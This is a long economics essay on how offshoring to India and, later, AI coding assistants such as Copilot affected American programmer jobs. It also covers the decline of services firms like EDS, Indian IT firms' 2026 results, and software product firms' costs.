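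Over the longer run, job titles matter a great deal. In the official descriptions, developers design software and programmers turn the designs into code. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* page adds that the duties overlap in some businesses, where programmers may have to take on design work. An employer can therefore retitle a programmer as a developer without changing the job much.

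The same page gives 121,200 programmers for 2024, but the household survey gives 325,000, even though it leaves out part-time and self-employed workers. The larger number comes from how people describe their own jobs, and the smaller one mostly from how employers classify them. Employers evidently classify many self-described programmers under other occupations.

Adding the two occupations together is safer. Blinder's figures for 2004 show 389,000 programmers and 777,000 software engineers, or 1.17 million in all. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* page lists 1.72 million developers in 2025, and adding the programmers counted in 2024 brings the total to about 1.84 million. That is an increase of nearly 60%, but the comparison is rough because the statisticians changed their categories in between.

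The American programming workforce did not shrink over these two decades, but offshoring may still have made it smaller than it would otherwise have been. Offshoring may also have created some of the new jobs, much as compilers did, if it helped companies afford more software. The totals are consistent with either possibility.

### Did exposed occupations grow more slowly?

If offshoring had destroyed jobs on a large scale, occupations more exposed to it should have grown more slowly than others. In *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, Ozimek (2019) tested this by comparing the scores of 414 occupations on Blinder's index with about a decade of job growth, using a large Census Bureau survey. Ozimek found no statistically significant relationship, whether or not large occupations were given more weight.

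In an extract in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen*, the New York Times reporter Ben Casselman wrote that Ozimek had data for 26 occupations that Blinder called highly offshorable. Fifteen had gained jobs and 11 had lost them, with a total loss of fewer than 200,000 over ten years. Data entry jobs declined, for example, while the number of actuaries kept growing. Blinder's second group gained more than 1.5 million jobs.

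Ozimek found that people in the high-scoring occupations had become more likely to work from home. He argued that this was because the technology that let a company hire a programmer in India also let it hire one in a cheaper part of the United States. Among all workers, the share working at home rose from 3.3% in 2000 to 5.2% in 2017.

This conclusion suited Ozimek's employer. He was chief economist at Upwork, an online marketplace where companies hire freelancers, which benefits when managers think well of remote work. His main test is still fairly easy to trust because it combines government data with somebody else's index. His claim that American freelancers can compete with foreign ones is weaker because it relies on Upwork's data about its customers.

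The test also can't detect losses that growing demand made up for. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 jobs, companies move 20,000 of them abroad, and new demand adds 25,000, so the occupation grows by 5%. If a second occupation loses no jobs to offshoring and also grows by 5%, the comparison will show no effect. This may well have happened to programmers, since demand for software grew quickly.

Ozimek's data also start too late, in 2007, when the number of full-time programmers had already fallen 30% from its 2000 level. His result is good evidence that offshoring did not cause mass unemployment among office workers after 2007, but it offers little evidence about what happened to programmers earlier, when year-2000 repairs had made companies comfortable with Indian suppliers.

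### What changed inside companies with captive centres

Tambe and Hitt (2012), in *Now IT's Personal*, covered those earlier years and compared companies rather than occupations. They studied how a company's American IT staff changed when it had a captive centre in India. To identify US companies with IT workers there, they used a professional networking site where people list their employer and location. They took the job histories of about 500,000 IT workers in the United States between 1995 and 2006 from a careers site.

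They classified a job as "tradable", meaning it could be done from abroad, if it scored above 92 on Blinder's index. That made programmers and systems analysts tradable, but not software engineers, IT managers, network administrators or salespeople.

In 1995 companies that would have Indian centres and companies that wouldn't had a similar mix of staff. By 2006 the tradable share had fallen by 8 percentage points in the first group and risen by 3 in the second. To allow for other differences, Tambe and Hitt estimated an equation of roughly this form:

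*tradable share = α × centre + effects of year, size, industry and staff characteristics*

Here *centre* is 1 for a company with IT staff in India and 0 for any other. The estimate of *α* was about −0.08, meaning that a company with a centre had a tradable share about 8 percentage points lower than a similar company without one. Opening a centre was associated with a fall in that share of about one percentage point a year.

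Tambe and Hitt also checked whether these companies had opened centres because they already needed fewer programmers at home. They looked for things that made offshoring easier or harder but had no obvious connection with the skills a company needed. A company with other kinds of staff in India could spread the cost of an office there, while a company whose IT staff had security clearances often couldn't send their work abroad. When they used only these differences to predict which companies offshored, the estimated effect was larger. The check isn't perfect, because secret work may require a different mix of skills, but a second pair of predictors, based on a company's industry rather than the company itself, gave broadly similar results.

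The study measures the mix of jobs, not their number. Consider a company with 100 IT staff in the United States, 50 of them in tradable jobs. The tradable share falls from 50% to about 42% if the company lays off 14 programmers, but it falls by the same amount if the company lays off nobody and hires 19 more managers and network administrators.

The results for hourly workers suggest that at least some jobs were lost. Many hourly workers were contractors, and they were more likely than salaried staff to do tradable work. At companies with Indian centres, hourly workers' share of the IT workforce was 2 to 3 percentage points lower, a difference equal to about a sixth of all hourly IT workers at those companies. Contractors are also easier to let go than employees, so some of the first people to lose work to offshoring may not appear in any count of layoffs.

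Tambe and Hitt couldn't observe most of the work that companies sent to outside suppliers in India. If some of the companies they classified as having no offshore centre used such suppliers, the real effect of offshoring was probably larger than they estimated. They also found no significant effect at IT services companies, perhaps because those companies needed technical staff close to their clients.

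The 3-point rise at companies without centres may help explain why national totals showed so little effect. A programmer who lost a job at a company with an Indian centre could find another at a company without one. The total number of programmers would then stay the same, even though that programmer had been laid off and had perhaps taken a pay cut.

The jobs that stayed also resembled the work that was hardest to hand over at the German financial company, where vendors struggled with anything that depended on knowing the client's business. People who talked to users or looked after equipment on site were hard to replace remotely. Knowing her employer's business probably protected a programmer from offshoring better than knowing another programming language.

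### Disney and Southern California Edison

Some companies replaced American staff with contract workers who came to the United States. In late 2014 Disney told about 250 IT employees, most of them in Florida, that they would lose their jobs. Around the same time, Southern California Edison, an electricity company, was cutting about 500 IT jobs, some 100 of them through voluntary departures. Contracting firms took over the work, and those at Edison included the Indian companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services. Some of the contracting firms' staff had H-1B visas, which allow skilled foreigners to work in the United States temporarily.

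Employees at both companies said they had to train their replacements before they left. Disney said its cuts were part of a reorganisation that would create more jobs than it eliminated. Some of the 250 found other positions there, but the teams themselves were displaced.

These 750 or so jobs were too few to show up in national figures, and even thousands of similar cases might not have changed the figures much. A contractor's programmer working in California on a temporary visa counts as a U.S. programmer, just like the employee she replaced, so the number of jobs falls only when work goes abroad. This is why Matloff wanted to know who held the jobs. He cited a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston finding that foreign workers had taken half of the new computing jobs in 1999. That figure doesn't show how many of them replaced somebody, since employers were also short of programmers that year.

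### Hiring after GitHub Copilot

AI coding assistants gave companies another way to get code with less American labour, and the evidence on their effects is now better than it ever was for offshoring. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 multinational companies that employed 38% of US programmers and were customers of GitHub, a platform where programmers store and review code. In January 2023 GitHub began selling these companies Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types and answers questions about existing programs. Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

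Companies that bought Copilot early were larger and had been hiring faster than the rest, so simply comparing the two groups would have been misleading. Raymond and Dillon instead used the date when each customer was due to review its GitHub contract. These dates were fixed before Copilot went on sale, and a review was a convenient time to buy it because the lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers were already meeting. A company with a review in February 2023 was therefore likely to get Copilot sooner than one with a review in November, for reasons unrelated to its hiring plans.

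A year after the review, companies were about 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than companies still waiting for theirs. They were also hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. Most companies didn't buy Copilot because of a review, so if the whole difference in hiring came from those that did, their own hiring must have fallen by much more:

*effect of Copilot = effect of a review on hiring ÷ effect of a review on adoption*

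In the logarithms Raymond and Dillon used, this is −0.079 ÷ 0.193 = −0.41, or a fall of about 34% in monthly hiring. Their main estimate, which uses quarterly data, is a fall of 29%. It is much less certain than the 7.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 61% to a rise of about 9%.

The calculation also assumes that contract reviews affected hiring only through Copilot. The assumption would fail if, for example, companies reviewed contracts and froze hiring as part of the same annual budget. But a general hiring freeze is an unlikely explanation, because reviews held before Copilot existed had no effect on technical hiring, and later ones had no effect on the hiring of accountants.

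Nobody seems to have lost a job as a direct result. Departures, which include both layoffs and resignations, did not change significantly, and neither did the number of technical staff. The fall in hiring was too small to detect reliably in the staff total. The average company had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so a 7.6% cut in hiring means 16 fewer hires over a year, or 2% of the technical staff.

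New graduates were affected most. Among companies that adopted Copilot because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones did not detectably fall. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into jobs that involved a lot of coding, and the estimates imply that adoption cut this to 52%. The experienced engineers hired after a review were, on average, 1.3 years further past their first degree than those hired before.

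Raymond and Dillon scored technical roles by how much of the work was coding, much as Blinder had scored occupations by how easily they could be moved abroad. Neither that score nor seniority alone predicted where hiring would fall. It fell in junior jobs that were mostly coding. Experienced engineers also write code, but much of their job is deciding how a system should work and checking what others have written. Ozimek's 414 occupations may have hidden similar differences, because a single score for "programmer" covers both a trainee following written instructions and someone who has looked after a bank's payment system for 20 years.

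In 2006, Matloff argued that if entry-level programming went overseas, Americans would have no way to become the architects and project managers whom the ACM expected companies to need. The number of developers has grown a great deal since then, so enough people evidently got the experience somewhere. Hiring fewer juniors could still cause a shortage of senior engineers later, and Raymond and Dillon mention this as a reason hiring might recover.

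Copilot was also only one reason why hiring fell. Between 2022 and 2024, technical hiring at these companies dropped by 29%, from 55 people a quarter to 39. Raymond and Dillon attributed between 10% and 51% of the drop to Copilot, depending on how widely they applied their estimates. Higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom are among the likely causes of the rest. As with the dot-com crash, a new source of cheap code arrived during a slump, and anyone who looked only at total hiring could easily have overestimated its effect.

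A coding assistant might have made offshoring more attractive by helping engineers in India understand unfamiliar programs without asking colleagues in America. It might also have replaced the engineers in India if they were doing the clearly specified work it handled best. Raymond and Dillon found no sign that companies shifted their hiring to India. Hiring there seemed to slow slightly more than at home, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial shift in either direction.

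The data end in June 2025, before most companies used coding agents. The enterprise versions of two popular agents, Claude Code and Cursor, came out that August and October. Raymond and Dillon note that agents, which need less supervision than Copilot did in the years studied, could replace more junior work or also affect experienced engineers. If companies cut hiring because they expected more from AI than it delivered, they might start hiring juniors again.

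## How offshore suppliers displaced older services firms

Most companies that employ programmers sell products such as cars or insurance, so cheaper code changes only a small part of their costs. A services firm sells its programmers' work, so EDS had to compete with Indian firms that offered the same work for less, while General Motors could hire those firms.

### Wages and the price of a contract

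In the first half of 2008, the last half-year before HP bought it, EDS had revenue of $10,988 million. Doing the work for its customers cost $9,652 million, or 88% of revenue, and selling and administration were another 9%, which left an operating profit of 3.4%. The cost of the work included computers and buildings, but on a programming contract nearly all of the cost is pay.

A rival with cheaper labour can therefore undercut most of the price. If both firms want the same profit margin, the rival can offer a price cut of

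*s × (1 − r × h)*

where *s* is labour's share of the older firm's costs, *r* is the rival's hourly labour cost as a fraction of the older firm's, and *h* is the number of hours the rival needs to do one hour's work. Suppose labour is 70% of costs, and the rival pays 40% as much per hour but needs 30% more hours. It can then charge 34% less. EDS could have matched about a tenth of that cut before it started losing money.

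Product firms are less exposed to price competition because programmers' pay is a smaller share of their costs. If that share is 20%, the same rival can undercut them by less than 10%.

An older services firm could hire in India too, but the switch was harder for it than for a newcomer. Suppose it has a $100 million contract staffed by Americans and keeps the customer by moving the work to India and charging $66 million. It loses a third of that revenue, owes severance pay, and needs about 50% more work to get back to its old size. An Indian firm that wins the same contract gains $66 million in revenue and has nobody to lay off.

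### Six firms from 2000 to 2017

Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys and Wipro were the best-known Indian firms. Their older American competitors included EDS, Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) and the smaller Perot Systems. The table shows rounded revenue in billions of dollars.

| Firm | 2000 | 2008 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDS | 19.2 | 22.1 | Part of DXC |
| CSC | 9.4 | 16.5 | Part of DXC |
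| Perot Systems | 1.1 | 2.8 | Sold in 2009 |
| TCS | Under 1 | 5.7 | 17.6 |
| Infosys | 0.2 | 4.2 | 10.2 |
| Wipro | Under 1 | 4.9 | 8.5 |

The EDS figures come from Nextgov's *EDS strong in earnings, contracts* (2001) and IT Jungle's *HP More Than Doubles Services Biz with EDS Acquisition*, which covers 2007. The financial years of CSC and the Indian firms end in March. Wipro's earlier figures include some businesses outside computing.

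The older firms' revenue grew before 2008. CSC's rose by about three-quarters and Perot Systems' more than doubled, although EDS's rose by only 15% in seven years, which was less than inflation. But the three Indian firms' share of the six firms' combined revenue rose from less than a tenth to about a quarter. By 2017 the Indian firms' combined revenue was $36 billion. DXC, which combined what was left of EDS and CSC, had revenue of about $25 billion in its first year.

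Infosys also earned more profit per employee than EDS, on much less revenue. EDS had 137,000 employees in 2007 and took in about $161,000 per employee, of which roughly $5,500 was operating profit. Infosys had about 91,000 employees in 2008 and took in only $46,000 per employee, but its operating margin of around 28% left it with roughly $13,000. TCS and Infosys still had margins of about 25% in 2017, when they employed some 387,000 and 200,000 people. With margins that high, the Indian firms could have charged even less, but apparently they only needed to be clearly cheaper than firms that paid American wages.

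Company accounts record this shift better than trade statistics do. In the *Services Offshoring Working Group Final Report*, Sturgeon, Levy and colleagues (2006) complained that the US government published data on 17 categories of traded services, compared with more than 16,000 categories of goods. They expected offshoring to affect particular industries much more than the economy as a whole.

### What became of EDS, Perot Systems and CSC

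EDS was in trouble before Indian competition could have hurt it much. The Indian firm Infosys had revenue of only about $200 million in 2000. According to Baseline's *A New Nimbleness*, EDS's net profit margin fell from 8.5% in 1993 to 2.3% in 1999, while customers complained about its service. A new management team then cut costs, and Tech Monitor reported an operating margin of 8.9% for the first quarter of 2001, the eighth consecutive quarter of year-over-year improvement.

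The recovery ended partly because of a $6.2 billion contract that EDS won in 2000 to build and run an internal network for the US Navy and Marine Corps. EDS had to pay for equipment and staff upfront and earned its fees as it connected each computer, which took far longer than planned. It lost more than $1 billion on the contract. IT Jungle describes 2003 to 2005 as years of stagnant sales and losses, and in 2004 EDS sold a software product business for about $2 billion to reduce its debts.

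By 2008 EDS was trying to copy its Indian rivals. Channel Insider's *EDS Earnings Show Services Giant Struggling* reported that EDS's chief executive, Ron Rittenmeyer, was counting on more offshoring and the early retirement of about 2,400 employees, less than 2% of the workforce, to raise revenue and profits. In the latest quarter, revenue had grown about 2% from a year earlier, and net income had fallen from $217 million to $189 million.

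HP bought EDS later that year and wrote down its services business by $8 billion in 2012. The reference article *Electronic Data Systems* dates the company's end to 3 April 2017, when it merged with CSC to form DXC Technology.

Perot Systems fared better. Ross Perot started it in 1988 after leaving EDS, which he had founded in 1962. Dell bought it in 2009 for $3.9 billion, or about 1.4 times its annual revenue, whereas HP had paid only 0.6 times annual revenue for EDS. Dell sold most of the business to the Japanese firm NTT Data in 2016 for about $3.1 billion. Perot Systems no longer exists under its own name, but it doesn't meet the test for displacement, because it more than doubled its revenue in eight years and then sold at a good price.

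CSC wrote off about $1.5 billion on a contract to install patient records systems for England's National Health Service. In 2015 it spun off its US government business, so the CSC that merged into DXC was much smaller than it had been in 2008.

DXC has shrunk ever since, to revenue of $12.9 billion in the year to March 2025. Part of the fall came from spinning off its US government business in 2018 and selling other businesses later. The causes of the rest are harder to separate. DXC inherited a lot of work running customers' data centres, and many customers have moved their programs to computers rented from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. DXC would have lost that work to cloud computing even if Indian labour had not been cheaper.

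Cloud computing can't explain what happened to EDS, however, because Amazon only began renting out computers in 2006. The Navy contract explains the losses of 2003 to 2005 better than Indian competition does. India had less than 1% of the world market for software services in the mid-2000s, so EDS can't have lost much of its work to Indian firms by then. But those firms could still have affected its prices, because a customer could use a bid from Infosys to get a discount from EDS without moving any work to India.

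Offshore competition is a better explanation for why EDS never regained its old margins. A firm with a margin of 8.9% can survive one disastrous contract, and the Navy losses were largely over after 2005. Yet EDS's margin was only 3.4% in 2008, when Infosys earned eight times as much profit per dollar of revenue. Debt and bad contracts had also used up money that EDS could have spent on moving to India earlier.

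### IBM and Accenture in India

IBM and Accenture also paid American and European wages, but they survived, and both hired heavily in India. IBM had about 9,000 employees there at the end of 2003, 43,000 by mid-2006 and around 130,000 in 2017, more than it had in the United States. Accenture had about 35,000 in India in 2007, when India overtook the United States as its largest location, and about 300,000 by the early 2020s.

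Hiring in India doesn't fully explain why some older services firms survived, because EDS also hired there and bought a majority stake in MphasiS, an Indian services firm, in 2006. IBM could more easily afford to shift work to India. IT Jungle put IBM's services margins at roughly twice those of EDS, and IBM also had profits from hardware and software to cover severance pay and falling prices.

Accenture's advantage probably came from the kind of work it did. It began as a consultancy that advised companies on how to organise their business and which systems to install, so its staff already worked closely with clients. Offshore vendors found knowledge of a client's business hardest to acquire, as the projects at the German financial company showed. Accenture could keep its consultants near the client and have the programming done in India. It also had fewer data centres than EDS and had taken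 over fewer employees from customers.

IBM succeeded only partly. In 2021 it spun off the business that ran customers' computers, the part of IBM most like EDS, as a separate company called Kyndryl with about 90,000 employees.

### How quickly new skills reach Bengaluru

Recent research suggests that older firms would have gained only a short lead by moving to newer technology each time Indian firms learned the old one. Wachs, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Global Division of Labor in Software*, used more than 60 million questions and answers from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. They grouped the topics into 237 skills and worked out where about three million users lived.

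Thirty-five of the skills were new, including some in deep learning, cloud computing and blockchain. Seven of them started in London, seven in Silicon Valley, five in New York and four in Seattle. Two started in Washington and two in Bengaluru, the only Asian city on the list. Chinese cities may be missing because many Chinese programmers use websites in their own language.

Wachs and colleagues then measured how long other cities took to specialise in each new skill, meaning that their programmers spent a larger share of their time on it than programmers worldwide. A city one standard deviation above average for already having people with related skills was 34% to 74% more likely to take up the new skill in a given period. Distance from the skill's starting point had little effect. Bengaluru is more than eleven times as far from Silicon Valley as Seattle is, but by their highest estimate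 this lowers a city's chance of taking up a skill in a given period by only 13%.

Indian cities have hundreds of thousands of programmers, many of them trained on a wide range of clients' systems, so they often have skills related to a new kind of service. An American firm that is first to offer one can expect Indian competition fairly soon. It can expect less competition on work that requires knowing one client's business, a kind of knowledge that Stack Overflow doesn't measure.

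Programmers who learn the newest skills don't necessarily do mostly high-value work. When Wachs and colleagues valued each city's mix of skills at American salaries, South Asian cities ranked lower on average than North American, European and East Asian ones. The lowest-paid skills were those used for routine web work, such as adapting WordPress sites and building forms. Coding agents do this work well, so Indian programmers may have more to lose from them than programmers in Tokyo or San Jose. The data end in 2023, before coding agents were widely used.

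### Indian firms' results in 2026

AI now threatens Indian firms in much the way they once threatened EDS. These are their results for July to September 2026:

| Firm | Revenue growth over a year | Operating margin | Change in staff over the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 2.8% | 24% | +4,258 |
| Infosys | 1.5% | 21% | +4,480 |
| HCLTech | 2.6% | 18.2% | +6,450 |
| Wipro | 0.6% | 16.5% | −6,716 |
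| Tech Mahindra | 7.2% | 14.8% | |

The growth rates and margins come from *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026), and the staff numbers come from *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026). The growth rates are in constant currency, which removes the effect of exchange rates. That effect is large because the firms earn mostly dollars, pounds and euros but report in rupees, and the rupee has been falling. *TCS Reports Strong Q2 Earnings* (Malik, 2026) gives TCS's growth in rupees as 11.2%, four times the constant-currency figure.

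Growth of 1% to 3% is very slow by the industry's past standards. Infosys grew by an average of more than 40% a year between 2000 and 2008. It expects no improvement soon, and in October it cut its forecast for the financial year from 1.5–3% to 1–2%. But slow growth doesn't necessarily mean displacement, and AI isn't the only possible cause. Clients have been cautious because of the economy. RTTNews' *Indian Shares Decline As IT Stocks Slump On AI-led Disruption Worries* reported that Accenture, which has a large consulting business and a very different mix of staff, also cut its forecast in June.

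### AI revenue and the older work

The firms argue that AI brings them more work than it takes away. TCS said in July that its AI revenue was running at $2.6 billion a year, and by the next quarter the figure was $3.1 billion, more than a tenth of its total revenue. Infosys (2026) reported that its AI revenue grew 29% in one quarter. Business Today's *AI revenue is surging at Indian IT firms* (2026) asked whether this revenue came from new demand or at the expense of traditional services.

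A rough calculation suggests that much of the new AI revenue replaced older work. TCS's annualized AI revenue rose by about $500 million between the two quarters, so its quarterly AI revenue rose by about $125 million. Its total revenue, $7,624 million in the first of those quarters, grew by 0.5%, or about $38 million, so its other revenue fell by about $87 million, a little over 1%. At Infosys, AI revenue grew by 29% to 10.5% of the total, while total revenue grew by 1.2%, so the rest shrank by about 1.3%. If that continued, the older work would shrink by roughly 5% a year.

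Part of that decline may be just relabeling. If a team that maintains a bank's programs starts using coding agents, the firm may count the whole contract as AI revenue, even though it hasn't lost or gained any business. The firms also define AI revenue differently from one another, so total revenue growth is a more reliable measure.

One of TCS's largest new deals, an $800 million contract with the Swedish bearing maker SKF, is hard to classify for the same reason. TCS described it as an "AI-led business transformation", but under it TCS will run SKF's infrastructure, applications, data and network, much like what EDS and IBM sold in the 1990s. The deal does support the firms' case in one respect, because it suggests that a company that wants to use AI throughout its operations may still prefer to pay somebody else to set it up and keep it running.

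### Prices and margins

AI lowers a services firm's revenue most directly when the client pays by the hour. If programmers finish a 100-hour job in 70 hours, the bill falls by 30%. Under a fixed price, the firm keeps the saving until the contract comes up for renewal, when the client asks for a share. Business Standard's *Value buying* (2026) reported that clients had negotiated lower prices on many contracts over the previous two years, and that managers thought the price cuts might be nearly over. Venu Lambu, chief executive of the services firm LTM, was less optimistic in Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026), saying that competition for traditional large deals had reached a price that "becomes a bit unmanageable".

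Even so, margins were steady at TCS and Infosys and rose at the other three firms. HCLTech attributed part of its improvement to its own use of AI. Indian firms also have higher margins than EDS had, which gives them more time to adapt. If TCS cut all its prices by 10% and saved nothing on costs, its margin would fall from 24% to about 16%. Under the same conditions, EDS would have gone from a 3.4% profit to a 7% loss.

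A longer-term danger for Indian firms is that their lower wages save customers less when a job takes fewer hours. Suppose a job takes 100 hours at $100 an hour in America or $40 in India, and sending it to India adds $2,500 for specifications and management. The customer saves $3,500 on a $10,000 job. If AI halves the hours in both countries and the extra cost stays the same, the customer saves only $500 on a $5,000 job and may decide that offshoring is not worthwhile. AI could also reduce the extra cost, for example by helping a new team understand an old program, which would keep offshoring attractive. The data on Copilot were too imprecise to show whether companies were moving jobs to India or away from it.

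### Hiring and share prices

TCS made the largest cut in staff. In July 2025 it announced plans to lay off 12,000 people, and The Week's *TCS Q2 net up 1.4 pc on wider margins* (2025) reported severance costs of 11.35 billion rupees (1,135 crore) for middle and senior employees. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *TCS Puts AI at the Center of its Operating Model* found from company filings that the workforce fell from 613,069 to 593,314 in one quarter. It has stayed nearly flat since, at 593,798 in June 2026. Over the year to September 2026, TCS's staff grew by less than 1% and its revenue by 2.8%, so revenue per employee rose about 2%.

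The new hires of autumn 2026 are weak evidence of recovery. Ramkumar Ramamoorthy of Catalincs, an advisory firm, told Business Standard that staff numbers usually rise in the September and December quarters because new graduates start work then. At HCLTech, 6,136 of the 6,450 people added were new to the profession. These firms evidently haven't stopped hiring juniors, but the multinationals that adopted Copilot cut junior hiring sharply. An Indian graduate costs a services firm much less than an American one costs a multinational, so the services firm saves less by replacing its graduates.

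Investors expected worse, and Business Today's *IT stocks set for worst performance in 18 years* (2026) reported on 1 July that shares in TCS, Infosys and Tech Mahindra were near their lowest prices of the past year. Business Standard's *Nifty IT rebounds 21% in over 4 months* (2026) reported that by mid-November the main index of Indian IT shares had risen 21% since the end of June but was still down 15.7% for the year. It must therefore have lost about 30% in the first half. Fund manager Shibani Kurian attributed part of the recovery to investors no longer believing that AI would wipe out the industry.

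TCS is also investing in data centres, a business that depends much less on wages. It plans to build up to one gigawatt of capacity in India over five to seven years, at a cost of more than $6.5 billion. The investment would make TCS less vulnerable to cheap code, but it would have to compete with cloud companies that have far more experience of running data centres.

For now, the largest Indian firms may be losing more business to smaller ones than to customers who write their own code with AI. The brokerage Choice Broking calculated that the largest firms grew by about 1.1% over the quarter and the next tier by about 5.4%. Tech Mahindra, the smallest of the five firms in the table, grew fastest of them, and the brokerage Motilal Oswal expects it to keep increasing its share of existing clients' spending. Smaller firms have fewer old contracts to reprice, so they can offer AI-assisted work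 at a low price without losing much revenue. Infosys had a similar advantage over EDS, because it could base its prices on Indian wages while EDS still had an American workforce to pay.

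## How cheap code affected software product firms

Programmers' pay is a smaller share of costs at a product firm than at EDS or Infosys, because a firm that rents out sales or accounting software also pays for salespeople, data centres and support staff.

### What a product firm spends its revenue on

Salesforce sells software for managing sales and customer service, and SAP sells systems that large companies use for accounts, stock and production. The percentages below use figures from Salesforce's *FY26 Annual Report* (2026) and SAP's *Financial Data*.

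| Share of revenue | Salesforce, year to January 2026 | SAP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the software and supporting customers | 16% | 18% |
| Installation and consulting | 6% | 9% |
| Research and development | 14% | 18% |
| Sales and marketing | 35% | 24% |
| Administration | 7% | 4% |
| Restructuring and other costs | 1% | Under 1% |
| Operating profit | 20% | 26% |

Salesforce spent more than twice as much on sales and marketing as on research and development. Most of the sales budget went to pay and commissions, and most of the development budget went to engineers' pay.

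Engineers spend only part of their time writing code, and estimates of how much vary widely. In *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025), 484 Microsoft developers surveyed in mid-2024 reported spending about 11% of their week on coding, 9% on debugging and 12% on meetings and other communication. Developers surveyed by the research firm IDC reported spending 16% of their time on application development (ITC.ua, 2025). In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), 21 developers reported spending 29% of their time writing code, or 53% including debugging and running tests. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a study with a figure above 60%, but that study counts debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) as coding.

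Multiplying these shares by the development budgets gives a rough idea of what coding costs:

| Share of developers' time | Coding as a share of Salesforce's revenue | Coding as a share of SAP's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 11% (new code only) | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 29% (all writing of code) | 4.2% | 5.2% |
| 60% (with debugging and refactoring) | 8.7% | 10.8% |

The calculation treats the whole development budget as developers' pay, which overstates the cost of coding. It also leaves out code written by people in other departments, such as consultants who adapt SAP's systems to a customer. The 11% may be low, because only 8% of the developers invited to the Microsoft survey completed it, and the company was running a security campaign that took up some of their time.

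### How far a rival could cut the price

In a hypothetical example, a customer pays $100 a year for a product. The vendor spends $20 on development, $20 on hosting and support, $30 on selling and $10 on administration, and keeps $20 as profit. Coding makes up half of the development cost, or $10, a share near the top of the range above. If coding becomes 80% cheaper for a rival of the same size, the rival saves $8.

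The rival can save more if it also has cheap labour in other departments. In the table, pay makes up half of the $20 for hosting and support, the rival's support staff cost 60% less, and its sales costs are 40% lower because it sells by phone and online from a low-wage country.

| Change | Saving | Price the rival can charge |
|---|---|---|
| Coding costs fall by 80% | $8 | $92 |
| Support staff cost 60% less | $6 | $86 |
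| Selling costs 40% less | $12 | $74 |
| The rival accepts a profit of $5 instead of $20 | $15 | $59 |

Cheap code accounts for less than a fifth of the $41 difference. Even without lower coding costs of its own, the older vendor could match a price of $92 and still make $12 per customer, but it would have much more trouble matching $59.

Customers also have to pay to switch. If moving the data and retraining staff costs $50 for every $100 of annual subscription, a customer who saves $8 a year by switching needs more than six years to recover the money, while one who saves $41 a year needs about 15 months. Salesforce put its attrition, the share of annual contract value it loses when customers leave or cut back, at about 8% in January 2026.

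The example assumes that the rival has as many customers as the older vendor, which a newcomer doesn't. As Steinmueller pointed out, software costs a great deal to create and very little to copy. The price of a product therefore has to cover

*F ÷ n + v + profit*

where *F* is the yearly cost of development, *n* the number of customers and *v* the cost of selling to one customer and serving them. A rival with a tenth of the customers and the same features would have to recover $200 of development from each one at the old cost of coding. With coding 80% cheaper it would still need $120, more than the older vendor's whole price. A newcomer therefore usually has to start with a much smaller program, or with investors who will pay for years of losses.

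### Microsoft, Oracle and SAP in India

The leading product firms also hired programmers in low-wage countries themselves, through captive centres. Microsoft (1998) announced a development centre in Hyderabad that would make Windows NT and its business software work with other companies' systems. A year later, the centre had 36 people (Microsoft, 1999). Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Opens Software Development Campus in India* (2004) reported 450 developers and a building with room for 1,600. By December 2023, Microsoft had more than 10,000 engineers at its Indian development centres, according to The Hindu's *Microsoft's IDC turns 25, poised for next big leap with AI*.

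Oracle moved a larger share of its development to India. Its president said around 2015 that 12,000 of its 36,000 product developers worked there, according to the Deccan Herald. These jobs have been less secure than their low wages might suggest. Oracle's total staff fell from 162,000 to 141,000 in its 2026 financial year, and People Matters cited estimates, unconfirmed by Oracle, that about 12,000 of the lost jobs were in India.

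The head of SAP's Indian laboratories said in Outlook Business' *SAP Labs Says India Hub Driving Global AI Innovation* that 40% of the company's research and development staff were in India. That seems a little high, because SAP's *Social Performance* lists 13,531 of 37,965 such staff, or 36%, in all of Asia and the Pacific at the end of 2025. But India's share is large and probably rising. SAP (2025) opened a €194 million campus in Bengaluru designed for more than 15,000 people, and its chief executive expects India to overtake Germany as the company's largest workforce, according to ThePrint's *Germany's SAP to 'over proportionally' hire in India, CEO says*.

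Suppose SAP's developers in Asia cost half as much as its developers elsewhere. If they all cost the higher amount, development would take 22% of SAP's revenue instead of 18%. If SAP had hired only in Europe and America, a challenger in Chennai would have had a 4-point advantage on top of its own lower costs, but SAP already makes that saving by hiring in Asia.

### Start-ups whose investors wanted them in India

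Investors often pressed start-ups to use cheap programmers. Aspray and colleagues listed venture capital firms among the causes of offshoring, because some insisted that the companies they financed use it to spend their money more slowly. Venture Intelligence (2003) republished a remark by the chief executive of one Californian start-up that investors were "practically compelling" companies to go to India. Business Today's *India Inside* (2003) reported that about 20 venture firms planned a tour of Mumbai and Bangalore that November. One investor told the magazine that splitting development between the United States and India could halve its cost, and another put the saving at two-thirds.

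Savings on this scale matter more to a start-up than to Salesforce because engineering may be most of a start-up's spending. A start-up that has $10 million and spends $5 million a year, $3.5 million of it on engineering, will run out of money in 24 months. If it halves its engineering bill, the money will last 37 months, which gives it another year to find customers.

People in the industry disagreed about whether offshoring saved start-ups money. Rosen Sharma, who ran the software firm Solidcore, argued at a conference covered by Tech Monitor that it saved nothing for companies less than about three years old. He said a 30% saving on labour wasn't worth having if each development cycle took twice as long. Mark Sherman of Battery Ventures disagreed, but he recommended offshoring only once a company had 30 or 40 developers. About two-thirds of his firm's 25 active companies were offshoring,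 and at least half of those had seen some success.

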